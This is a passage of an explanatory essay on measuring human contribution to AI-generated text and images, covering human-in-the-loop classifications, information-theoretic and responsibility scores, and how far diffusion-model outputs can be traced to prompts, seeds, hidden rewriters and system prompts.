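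They call a question a "real query" if the person's answer can change which outputs are possible. Permission to halt the machine does not count. This gives them three kinds of set-up:

- Trivial monitoring: the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. The machine computes what mathematicians call a total function, with an output for every input that does not depend on the person.
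- Endpoint action: the machine asks one real query at the very end, and the answer is the output. This is a many-one reduction.
- Involved interaction: the machine asks more than one real query, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, and goes on computing between them. This is a Turing reduction.

In their example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole journey with the driver, from the destination to the number of stops. If the teacher's prompt counts as the machine's input, accepting or rejecting a single poster would be trivial monitoring, choosing among several would be endpoint action, and a weekend of revisions would be involved interaction.

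The two schemes differ on how to classify a doctor who can only sign the list or refuse it. For Baum and Laux, she is in the loop because nothing happens without her signature. Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor, which they treat as a form of being on the loop, because she cannot affect the list's contents. Legislators who required "a human in the loop" would therefore need to specify which scheme they meant.

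Chiodo and colleagues also claim that explaining a system unavoidably trades off against assigning legal responsibility for what it does. The person learns something about what the machine is doing from each real query, so a long exchange breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But the more often the person and the machine hand the work back and forth, the harder it is to tell whose step caused a failure. In endpoint action, the calculation stays hidden, but the human's part is obvious because it is a single choice at the end.

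This is plausible, but it does not follow from the mathematics. The definitions allow an engineer to save every answer and rerun the program with one of them changed. If the program is deterministic, the rerun would show exactly what difference that answer made. Chiodo and colleagues say that the effect of recorded answers may still be unknown. They have a point when answers interact, since twenty yes-or-no answers can combine in more than a million ways, which can make attribution difficult in long exchanges.

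The other side of the trade-off is also weaker than it looks. Endpoint action makes it easy to identify who made the final choice, but Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that this person may be only a scapegoat.

### Surprise and shared information

Neither scheme measures how much a person contributed. The measures that try to do so come from information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948. It measures information by how surprising an event is. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, in units called bits. Heads on a fair coin has a probability of one half and a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent events add up. Two heads in a row have a probability of one in four and a surprisal of 2 bits, 1 bit for each toss.

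Entropy, written H, is the average surprisal of something uncertain. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for anything with two outcomes. A coin that always lands on heads has zero entropy.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster is right 90% of the time, whether she predicts rain or dry weather. Before hearing the forecast, a listener faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather. Afterwards, the predicted weather has a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and the opposite has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.32 bits. The average surprisal is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy of the weather given the forecast, written H(weather|forecast).

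The forecast has removed the other 0.53 bits of uncertainty. That amount is the mutual information between the forecast and the weather, which measures how much the listener learns about one by knowing the other.

### How much of a text comes from the prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply this idea to writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Anyone with access to those probabilities can run the model over a finished text and add up the surprisals of its tokens.

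They do this twice. The first run, without the prompt, gives the text's total information, I(y), where y is the text. The second run includes the prompt, x, and gives I(y|x), the surprise that remains once the model has seen what the person wrote. The difference is the information that the prompt and the text share, and dividing it by the total gives the human contribution:

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

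An article might have 500 bits of surprisal. If someone asked only for "an article about bees", the prompt might reduce this to 420 bits, and the human contribution would be 80/500, or 16%. If the person had pasted in a complete draft and asked the model to polish it, most of the article would be easy to predict, so the surprisal might fall to 40 bits and the human contribution would be 92%.

A low percentage can correspond to a very large effect. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses the numerator of the same fraction and explains that a prompt worth b bits makes the model 2ᵇ times as likely to produce that exact text. The request for an article about bees made this particular article about a trillion trillion times as likely, yet its percentage was only 16%.

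To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, and abstracts of research papers and patents. They asked language models to write new versions from the full text, a summary, the title, or a subject of a few words. They didn't use the subject for poems. The scores generally decreased in that order, as they should if less input means a smaller human contribution.

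Xie and colleagues also showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs, and asked which of each pair had more human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure in 95.93% of pairs. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the study used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the share of information that came from the human input. The annotators were therefore estimating the formula by eye, so their agreement does not show that it matches what people usually mean by contribution.

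Xie and colleagues applied the measure to real conversations with ChatGPT, using another model, Llama-3, to estimate the probabilities. One editing request scored 92.86%, and one creative writing request scored 16.14%. Both figures are plausible, but they partly depend on things the user did not do. With the same title, a longer article gets a lower score, as does one generated at a higher "temperature", the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Two people could type identical prompts and get different scores because their software settings differed.

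The measure works only for text, so it cannot score the teacher's poster. Xie and colleagues explain that images may not divide into separate symbols as text does, and that a written prompt and a picture are in different media. They hope the general approach will extend to pictures, since image generators also work with probabilities. They also say that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or authorship.

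### Raising the score with meaningless text

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could inflate their measured share by telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing, and found little effect. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a method that works. They asked models to write news articles from titles and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt, but a model that has the prompt only needs to copy it, so the measure attributes nearly all of the code to the prompt.

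With Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, although the codes added nothing to the news. In a smaller comparison, a title with eight codes scored higher than a prompt containing the article's key ideas.

Amin and colleagues also scored the same text with and without the codes in the recorded prompt. For one set of articles by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average human contribution was 85% with the full prompt and 15% without the codes. A company that kept the full prompt and a teacher who saw only part of it could reach opposite conclusions about who wrote an essay.

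This happens because the score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by how surprising each part is, regardless of how important it is. Suppose an article has 400 units of surprisal and a score of 0.40, and someone adds codes with 100 units and a score of 0.95. The codes make up a fifth of the total surprisal, so the new score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51.

The codes are also a problem for the tracing argument. A reader can match every character of "PX-7A9-A11" to the prompt, so the code has perfect input-output traceability, but it adds nothing of value to the article.

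Pass discusses the same weakness but does not think it makes the measure wrong. In his view, the measure gives the correct value for whatever its user defines as the product, so the user should choose a sensible definition. If the product is a mathematical proof and a program can check it, the measure can exclude the exact wording and any random codes. But no program can check whether a news article or a poster is good. Pass suggests having another program reword the text before scoring it, in the hope that this would remove meaningless additions, but he leaves this for future work.

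Pass's measure also counts the time a model spends "thinking" before it answers, which Xie and colleagues leave out. A hint may help mainly by making a long search unnecessary. If a hint is worth 10 bits on Pass's measure, reproducing the result without it would typically take 1,024 times as much computation.

A more basic problem is that a record of the conversation does not show who wrote the prompt. Suppose a student's prompt accounts for 80% of an essay, but the student may have copied it from another chatbot. The true human contribution is then either 80% or zero. A method that uses only the conversation must give the same estimate in both cases. The estimate that minimizes the largest possible error is 40%, which is off by 40 points either way. Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that measuring human contribution requires evidence of how the text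 was produced.

### How much the human changes the machine's decision

The doctor's situation is the reverse of the prompter's because the machine produces a result before she acts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduces a measure of how much difference the human makes to the result in such cases. Its main example is a weapon that identifies targets, but the measure applies equally to a hospital alarm.

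Suppose the hospital replaces its ranking with an alarm that marks each patient as urgent or not urgent, and the doctor decides whether to send a nurse. Call the alarm's result Y and the final action Z. Someone who does not know what the alarm said faces an uncertainty of H(Z) about the action. Once they know, the uncertainty that remains is H(Z|Y). Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else in the system adds noise, so whatever the alarm leaves unexplained must come from the doctor. Her share of the total is:

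Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The score is 0 if the alarm's result completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the alarm. In the general version, Y includes everything the machine measured and computed, as well as its final recommendation.

Imagine that the alarm marks half of all patients as urgent, and that the doctor departs from it 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. Nurses then visit half of the patients, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the alarm's result is known, the doctor follows it with probability 0.95 and departs from it with probability 0.05:

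H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29

Her responsibility score is therefore about 0.29. If she departs from the alarm only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.08.

| How often the doctor departs from the alarm | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

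In the last row, a doctor who always does the opposite of what the alarm recommends scores zero, because anyone who knows the alarm's result can predict what she will do. The score measures how unpredictable her actions are given the machine's output, not how often she disagrees with it.

When Douer and Meyer assume that users act rationally and want the same things as the designers, the human's score falls as the machine improves. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may formally have an important role but contribute almost nothing.

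They also find that in-the-loop and on-the-loop set-ups have the same score if the human makes the same decisions in both, even though one requires pressing a button to fire and the other requires pressing it to prevent firing. In that case, the score does not reflect the difference between a gate and a switch, on which Baum and Laux base their whole scheme.

Xie and colleagues credit the machine with everything the human's input does not explain, while Douer and Meyer credit the human with everything the machine's output does not explain. Both methods count random variation as unexplained, so a language model's random choice of words lowers the user's score, while a doctor's random decisions raise the doctor's.

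### Random overrides and careful agreement

Suppose three doctors use the same alarm. The first ignores the patients' records, rolls a twenty-sided die for each patient, and reverses the alarm's result whenever she rolls a one. The second spends ten minutes on every record and corrects the alarm in the 1% of cases where she finds it is wrong. The third signs everything without reading it.

The doctor who rolls a die scores 0.29, the one who takes her job seriously scores 0.08, and the one who does nothing scores 0. These scores are a reasonable measure of causal influence, because the die decides what happens to one patient in twenty. But they fail as a measure of moral responsibility, because the doctor who takes her job seriously scores much closer to the one who does nothing than to the one who rolls a die.

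If the alarm improved until it made no mistakes, the second doctor would still read every record, but she would always agree with the alarm, so her score would be 0, the same as the third doctor's. Yet if the alarm later failed and a patient died, the third doctor would be to blame for not looking. Negligence is often a failure to do something, and a formula that compares only the machine's results with the final actions cannot detect it.

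A higher responsibility score can even go with worse decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They classified rectangles of different lengths as intact or defective items, aided by a red or green light from an automated system. For half of the students, the intact and defective rectangles were hard to tell apart. When these students worked with an accurate system, their score should have been 12%, but it was 46%, because they relied too much on their own judgment. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

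*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates the score for a real job at a cheese factory. An alert indicates that a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, and the operator's own judgment is right about 90% of the time. Cleaning a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even if the operator thinks the tank is full after an alert, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Following the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to follow the alert, so the operator's score is zero.

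Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory about an operator who had followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. An operator thought he had little responsibility for the loss, but his shift supervisor considered him fully responsible, and two managers gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues take this as a sign that outsiders blame operators too much, though they describe the answers as anecdotal.

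The managers may have had a point. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room, but the operator could have called him, as the real supervisor pointed out. The calculation accounts for cleaning and for climbing up to look, but not for a phone call. A responsibility score of zero therefore shows only that the operator added nothing if he had no better option than those in the model.

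In another of the stories, an operator doubts the alert, climbs a ladder to look inside the tank, finds that it is empty and cleans it. His action matches the alert's recommendation, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that he inspected the tank. The formula would give the same result for him as for a colleague who followed the alert without checking.

Other measures of causal responsibility can give the opposite result. One earlier model, which Douer and Meyer describe, defines a person's responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference to the outcome. In a unanimous vote by a committee of three, one other member would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each member's responsibility is 1/2. The doctor's ResQu score is 0, but her responsibility under this model is 1 even if she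 agrees with the alarm every time, because she has the final say over every patient and nothing else has to change.

Both numbers are correct, but the first measures whether she could have changed this outcome, and the second measures how much her decisions usually add to the alarm's. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* takes a third approach, using equations that describe how each event depends on others. An investigator can use them to calculate what would have happened if a person or a machine had acted differently.

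### Judging a single decision

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot be calculated for just one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two measures for single events.

The first measure is the human's share of the information behind a decision. It compares the best estimate from all the evidence with the estimates from the machine's evidence alone and from the human's evidence alone. The closer the overall estimate is to the machine's, the smaller the human's share. The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew. It compares the action's expected value with that of their best option.

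In one example, an alarm reports a problem, and the alarm alone would put the probability of a problem at 72%. The operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Together, the two give a probability of 8%. This is much closer to the operator's estimate, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator ignores the alarm, and there turns out to be a problem. The decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because ignoring the alarm was the best choice on the evidence available.

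These measures come closer to moral judgment, since people also distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. But they take the person's evidence as given. If the duty doctor knew only the man's rank, her share of the information would be zero and signing the list might be reasonable. The measures don't address whether she should have gone to see him first, which may be what his family cares about most.

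### Choosing one of four pictures

Many image generators produce several pictures for each prompt. In *Expertise elevates AI usage (2025)*, every prompt produced four, and the single word "wilderness" produced a complex image of a cabin. Suppose the teacher gets four posters and chooses one.

If a teacher is equally likely to choose any of four posters, her choice has a surprisal of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. This is the most that choosing one of four can add on average. If 70% of teachers would choose the same poster and 10% would choose each of the others, the average surprisal falls to about 1.36 bits, because her choice is easier to guess.

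Her poster has just over three million colour values at 8 bits each, so the uncompressed file contains about 25 million bits. That figure overstates the poster's surprisal, because an image generator does not give every arrangement of colours the same probability, but the surprisal would still be far more than 2 bits.

Comparing more versions adds little information. If she spent a weekend comparing two hundred versions and chose one, her choice would add at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, which is less than the 8 bits that a single letter usually takes up in a text file. Repeated choices add up faster. If she chose one of four pictures, then one of four variations on it, and so on for ten choices, she would follow one of 1,048,576 possible paths and add up to 20 bits, as much as answering twenty yes-or-no questions.

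The number of bits does not depend on her reasons. Suppose three of the four posters contain an offensive caricature and she chooses the fourth because it does not. If all four were equally likely beforehand, her choice counts as 2 bits. It would also count as 2 bits if she chose with her eyes closed or picked an offensive poster on purpose. *Who Shaped What? (2026)*, which reviews earlier research on creative work with AI, points out that people do not judge contributions by the amount of human or AI activity alone. Parents at the school would probably care more about why she rejected three posters than about how many she had to choose from.

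## How far a generated image can be traced to its prompt

Step 3 of the tracing argument is the claim that people who generate images can trace the output to their input. The teacher typed fifteen words and got a picture with a clock tower. Whether she can trace the clock tower to anything she typed depends on how the generator works and on what happens to her words before they reach it.

### From noise to a picture

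Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a captioned picture, mix random noise into it and have a neural network predict the noise. They repeat this with millions of pictures and different amounts of noise. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, describe the mixture with a formula equivalent to this one:

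z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here z₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set the proportion of each at step t. If the network predicts ε well, simple algebra gives an estimate of z₀.

To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone:

1. A text encoder turns each word or part of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. A random number generator fills a grid with noise. The grid stands for a compressed version of the picture.
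3. The network predicts the noise in the grid. Its attention layers mix the numbers for the words into every patch of the grid, which is how the prompt influences the picture.
4. The program removes part of the predicted noise and runs the network again. Yamamoto and colleagues used a model called Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 such steps.
5. A decoder expands the grid into a full-size picture.

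The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. A different seed gives different noise, and so a different picture of the school fair. Most people never see the seed because the program picks one for them.

Guidance strength, written w, sets how strongly the prompt pulls on the picture. At each step, the program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

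prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1, the program uses the prediction made with the prompt. At w = 7.5, it multiplies the prompt's effect by that number, which usually makes the picture follow the words more closely but reduces the variety between seeds.

Some generators, called autoregressive models, build a picture one token at a time, as language models do with text. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the seed affects the image here too, as *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) points out.

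Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six models and found that the same prompt and seed often give different pictures, though they should give the same one. Companies process requests in batches to save money, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives a slightly different sum, and small differences can grow into visible ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between a picture made alone and the same picture made in a batch fell to 0.261 for one autoregressive model, and to 0.229 when that model always took the most likely token and used no random numbers. One diffusion model at its usual precision gave identical pictures either way.

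Conde and colleagues also repeated runs under the same conditions and got identical pictures each time, so the variation is not random. Someone who wanted to recreate the teacher's poster might therefore need to know which chip made it and what other people's requests that chip was processing at the time. Even a perfect replay would reproduce the clock tower without explaining why it appeared.

### Prompts the user did not write

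Many systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. *DEsignBench* (2023) describes how ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed descriptions for the image generator DALL-E 3. According to *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 also rewrote prompts that software sent directly to DALL-E 3, and users could not see this happen.

Rewriting the user's prompt before generating an image is now common. *Lens* (2026), which presents a newer image model, includes instructions that forbid its rewriter from changing the objects or actions the user described but let it add "reasonable visual details" to make the picture concrete. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a system that can first ask the user questions. It then writes a description of 100 to 180 words, making the most likely choice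 for anything visually important that the user never mentioned.

Suppose a rewriter expanded the teacher's fifteen-word prompt to 150 words and added "a clock tower in the background". The clock tower in the image would then come from words she didn't write. The company could trace it to those exact words if it kept the longer prompt, but the teacher could do so only if the company showed her that prompt.

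### Sorting the details of the poster

The teacher could find out more by running her prompt again with other seeds. Suppose she switched off any rewriting, made twenty posters and counted what was in them:

| Feature | Posters that include it | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncy castle and cake stall | 20 | The prompt |
| Children | 20, with between 5 and 14 in each | Training, with the seed deciding how many |
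| Striped awning | 17 | Training |
| Spaniel | 2 | The seed |
| Clock tower | 1 | The seed |

The model learned to associate school fairs with children and awnings from the pictures its makers trained it on. The effects of training and the seed overlap, because the seed can only select from what training made possible. A clock tower appeared because some of the training pictures of fairs include one, while a submarine would probably never appear.

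*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compared pictures that differed only in their seed with pictures that differed only in one style word, and concluded that the seed is critical to a picture's fundamental characteristics. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the starting noise strongly influences colours, poses and composition regardless of the prompt. A lion and a cat made from the same seed often share a pose or a layout.

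*VisualPrompter* (2025) seems to conflict with these results. It found that seeds made almost no difference to its scores for how well pictures matched their prompts, and suggests that seeds affect layout more than content. But those scores are averages over more than a thousand prompts, so a good seed for one picture can cancel out a bad one for another. They don't show how much the seed matters for a single picture, such as the teacher's poster. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) cites evidence that many wrong counts and positions depend on the seed.

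Yamamoto and colleagues looked at when these details appear. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the image network's internal numbers, partway through the process. Some questions were about things in the prompt. Others were about things the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". (It turned out dark green.)

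Answers about the prompt were about equally accurate at every stage, while answers about details it didn't specify tended to improve as the picture developed. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were fairly readable after six of the 28 steps, and textures, clothing, hair and colours became readable later. If the poster developed the same way, the castle's position was probably settled before the awning's pattern. However, these results come from a single model, and a wrong answer could mean that the detail did not exist yet or that the language model failed to read it.

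### Defaults

When a prompt leaves out a detail, models often fill in the same one each time. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a doctor who is always a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. A user can easily miss a default like this because nothing in the picture looks wrong.

It matters whether the user could have overridden the default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) proposes testing this by measuring how often a model draws the stereotype when the prompt is neutral, then comparing how often it follows requests for the stereotype and requests for the opposite. If a model nearly always drew a woman when asked for a female doctor, a user unhappy with the default could change it with one word. If it often failed to, a user who noticed the default still couldn't reliably change it.

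In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave the image generator Midjourney 130 short prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including misspelled words, invented names, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts produced nearly the same picture. The researchers identified ten of these recurring pictures, which they called default images, and gave them names such as "Lady-Birdhead", a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Style words changed the look of a default image but not its subject. In longer prompts, the words that Midjourney did recognise usually determined the picture.

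To see whether ordinary users get similar pictures from dissimilar prompts, researchers searched 757,728 pictures that people had made from prompts of up to 25 characters. They found 4,715 clusters of such pictures, which together held just under 5% of the sample. The true rate on Midjourney could be quite different, since most prompts are longer and the result depends on where the researchers set their thresholds.

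Their experiment with 48 people is the most relevant to tracing. They generated a picture from a prompt about a woman with a raven on her head, but replaced "raven" with the nonsense word "Greagoft". Participants saw the picture beside the original prompt and gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.9 out of 7. A different picture, shown beside the prompt that had produced it, averaged 4.6. When the researchers replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt, the mismatch was easier to see and the average was 2.6.

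So people can be convinced that a picture reflects a word the generator never received. The experiment used only four pictures, too few to show how often this happens, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on looking at a picture to tell where its features came from.

### Hidden instructions and the people in the picture

The teacher did not specify the ages, hairstyles or skin colours of the children on the poster. Some of these details may depend on a system prompt, a standing instruction that the company attaches to every request.

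*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image models on 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures made from each prompt. Four of the models use a large language model to process the prompt, and four do not. Those that use one followed prompts better but produced a more skewed mix of people by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Asking for one characteristic could also add others that the prompt didn't specify. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

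The two groups of models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that system prompts cause the difference. Park and colleagues therefore examined how the language models handled neutral prompts such as "A botanist". When they converted the internal representation back into words, gendered terms often appeared, but much less often once they removed the system prompt. The decoded words matched the gender of the people in the finished pictures 64% of the time, though chance could account for much of this agreement. If 70% of the texts and 70% of the pictures showed men, with no connection between them, they would still agree 58% of the time.

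A better test is to change only the system prompt. Park and colleagues replaced the fixed system prompt with one written for each request, which asked for variety in whatever the user had left open. The mix of people became more even, although the part of the system that draws the picture had not changed. One model, Qwen-Image, scored almost the same as before on a separate test of following prompts (0.874, down from 0.877). This is good evidence that text the user never sees affects who appears in the picture.

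### Objects the prompt only mentions

If the teacher had typed "no dogs" and got a spaniel, she could trace the spaniel to the word "dogs", even though she had asked for an image without dogs.

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, use the term "over-realization" for cases where a model draws something the prompt mentions in a way the prompt does not call for. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Google's Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Huang and colleagues collected 698 prompts in which an object is absent, exists only in somebody's thoughts, is part of a comparison, or is hidden from view. They ran the prompts on eight systems and used another AI model to label the results. Its labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

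The systems over-realized between 41% and 73% of the pictures. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept most of their prompts only after seeing a model fail on them. They also tested 397 prompts that real users had written, selected by wording alone:

| What the prompt says about the object | Share of pictures that over-realize it |
|---|---|
| It is absent | 60% |
| Somebody imagines, remembers or believes it | 51% |
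| It is part of a comparison | 28% |
| It is hidden from view | 80% |

Coincidence explains little of this, because when Huang and colleagues replaced the object's name in their own prompts with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of the pictures in any group. The three commercial systems did much better than the open ones on prompts with "no" or "without", failing on at most 12% of them in the main test, but they were no better with hidden objects.

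Rewriting a prompt helped mainly when the rewriter didn't mention the unwanted object. Ideogram's rewriter often left it out and eliminated 58% of the failures. Qwen's rewriter usually kept the word and stated that the object was absent, and it raised Qwen-Image's failure rate on these negative prompts from 64% to 81%.

These failures show that input-output traceability is ambiguous. A feature of an image can match a word in the prompt and still go against what the person wanted. The argument is about tracing a result to "what they asked for", which takes more than finding a matching word.

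### Getting a result by asking for it

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its concept of control from the same branch of engineering as the original loop between a person and a machine. It treats a conversation with an AI model as a control process. The user types something, the model produces a result, a program measures one feature of that result, and the user types again.

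Suppose the feature is the number of children on the poster. The reachable set is every number the teacher could get from a given starting point, such as an earlier message or picture, by typing some series of permitted prompts. The controllable set is every number she could get whatever the starting point, although GenCtrl's estimates allow for some exceptions, usually 10%.

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues work out how many samples are enough. If the feature has N possible values, the number of samples m must satisfy:

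m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

δ is the acceptable chance of missing something, and p is the frequency below which the researchers ignore a result. With 21 possible values (0 to 20 children) and δ and p both at 5%, the formula gives 118 posters. If none of them showed seven children, the teacher could be 95% confident that her prompts produce seven children less than 5% of the time. This guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt she sampled, so a cleverly worded one might still produce seven children.

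A number can be reachable without being easy to request. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, or how closely the result matches the request. Their tests of image models covered three features:

- Number: they asked for between 0 and 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, usually produced more objects when they asked for more, but its typical error was about 3.5 objects.
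- Position: they asked for an object in the centre or in one of the four corners. The models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could reach all five positions, but it often chose the wrong one.
- Colour saturation: they asked for a percentage between 0 and 100. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, reached the whole range, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1.

The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while its appendix says these two models are controllable in theory. The appendix's claim fits the paper's definition, since every level of saturation came up for some request. But a person who wanted 30% saturation would have to keep generating pictures until one looked right. Few people would phrase the request as a percentage, and "muted colours" might have worked better.

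Three small language models also had trouble. Without examples to copy, none could produce every requested level of formality within five turns of conversation, but two could when the first message included five examples.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested how well users could steer an image model towards a chosen picture. They showed people a picture that a model had made and gave them five attempts to reproduce it with the same model, so the goal was known to be possible. The study covered ten image models and 554 goal pictures. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A program that reworded the first prompt without seeing the goal achieved more than half of the users' improvement.

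Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges thought that a person's last prompt described the goal better than it described the resulting picture 62% of the time, so users had often said what they wanted and got something else. People did more than twice as well when they chose between suggested pictures instead of rewriting their prompts. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so people may well do better with current ones. But Vafa and colleagues found only small differences between the older and newer models they tested.

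### Linking words to parts of a picture

Some tools try to show users which words in a prompt produced which parts of an image. The designers Wang and colleagues interviewed had trouble with this because a language model had written most of their prompts. One said it took a long time just to find the passage that needed editing.

The tool GenTune extracts a list of labels from the expanded prompt, such as "vintage cars". When a designer clicks on something in the picture, one program finds its outline and another compares that region with every label. GenTune shows the label that fits best and opens the matching passage of the prompt. The designer can then change the passage and generate the picture again with the same seed, which keeps most of the rest of the picture in place.

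Wang and colleagues tested GenTune with 15 professional designers and five students. Each participant followed instructions like those a client might give, revising one picture with GenTune and another with a similar program that showed the full prompt but had no labels. They took an average of 9.2 minutes and 5.3 rounds with GenTune, compared with 12.5 minutes and 6.8 rounds with the other program. They also rated GenTune higher for control and for helping them understand how the prompt related to the picture. Three designers then used it at work for three days, and one finished a job in two hours that she had expected to take eight.

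The results are encouraging, but they rest on the designers' own ratings, and nine of the 20 designers had helped with the interviews that shaped the tool. Nobody checked how often the labels were right, and several participants found wrong ones, especially in crowded scenes.

After the picture is finished, GenTune finds the label that most resembles the selected region, so the label doesn't show what caused that region either. If the teacher clicked on the clock tower and no label mentioned one, GenTune would still offer the nearest match, perhaps "school building". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that labels fail for things the prompt never named.

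Editing the prompt gives better evidence of which words produced which parts of the image. If the teacher changes "bouncy castle" to "helter-skelter", keeps the seed and sees only the castle change, she has good reason to think the words "bouncy castle" produced the castle. In practice, other things often change as well. One designer lost a building she liked, and another tried to replace one blackboard with a painting and replaced them all.

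Attribution maps use information from inside the generator. To make a map for the word "castle", a program records how much weight the attention layers give that word when they update each patch of the grid, then displays those weights as a heat map over the picture. The brightest area should cover the castle.

Huang and colleagues used such maps to study over-realization, in which a model draws an object that the prompt only mentions. Given the prompt "His vest is as green as a cucumber", one model put a cucumber on the man's head, and the map for "cucumber" was brightest there. When they rewrote the prompt so that he held a cucumber, the map was brightest at his hand. Across three models, words for objects that a prompt only mentioned received 83% to 90% of the attention they received when the prompt requested the object. Words such as "no" and "like", which should have kept the object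 out, received less attention than ordinary words. The cucumber map correctly shows which word was involved, but not that the original prompt didn't request a cucumber.

Maps are even less help with the clock tower. Each map is made for a word in the prompt, and no word there stands for a clock tower. In generators whose attention layers divide a fixed total between the words, the weight from the patches showing the tower must still go somewhere, so the tower might light up on the map for "school". The map would not show that another seed would have put a tree there. If a rewriter had expanded the prompt, the map would link the image to the rewriter's words.

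Attention is also only a sign of influence. To show that part of a network affects a feature, researchers have to change that part and see whether the feature changes. Yamamoto and colleagues made pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door. They scored 1,375 components of the network and copied the outputs of the highest-scoring ones from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of four components switched the feature in 56% of pictures, and copying those of 32 switched it in 86%, compared with 12.5% for 32 components chosen at random. This method is progress in following the steps inside a generator, but it requires access to the network and a specific feature to look for.

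### What users can trace

Users can trace some features of a picture, such as the castle and the stall, to their prompt. If the company rewrites prompts without showing the rewritten version, the teacher cannot tell whether any other detail came from the rewriter, the model's training or the random seed.

She has no process traceability. Engineers have a little, because they can replay a run if they saved all the settings, read some details of the picture before it is finished, and identify components that affect a particular feature. These methods don't yet explain why the clock tower is there.

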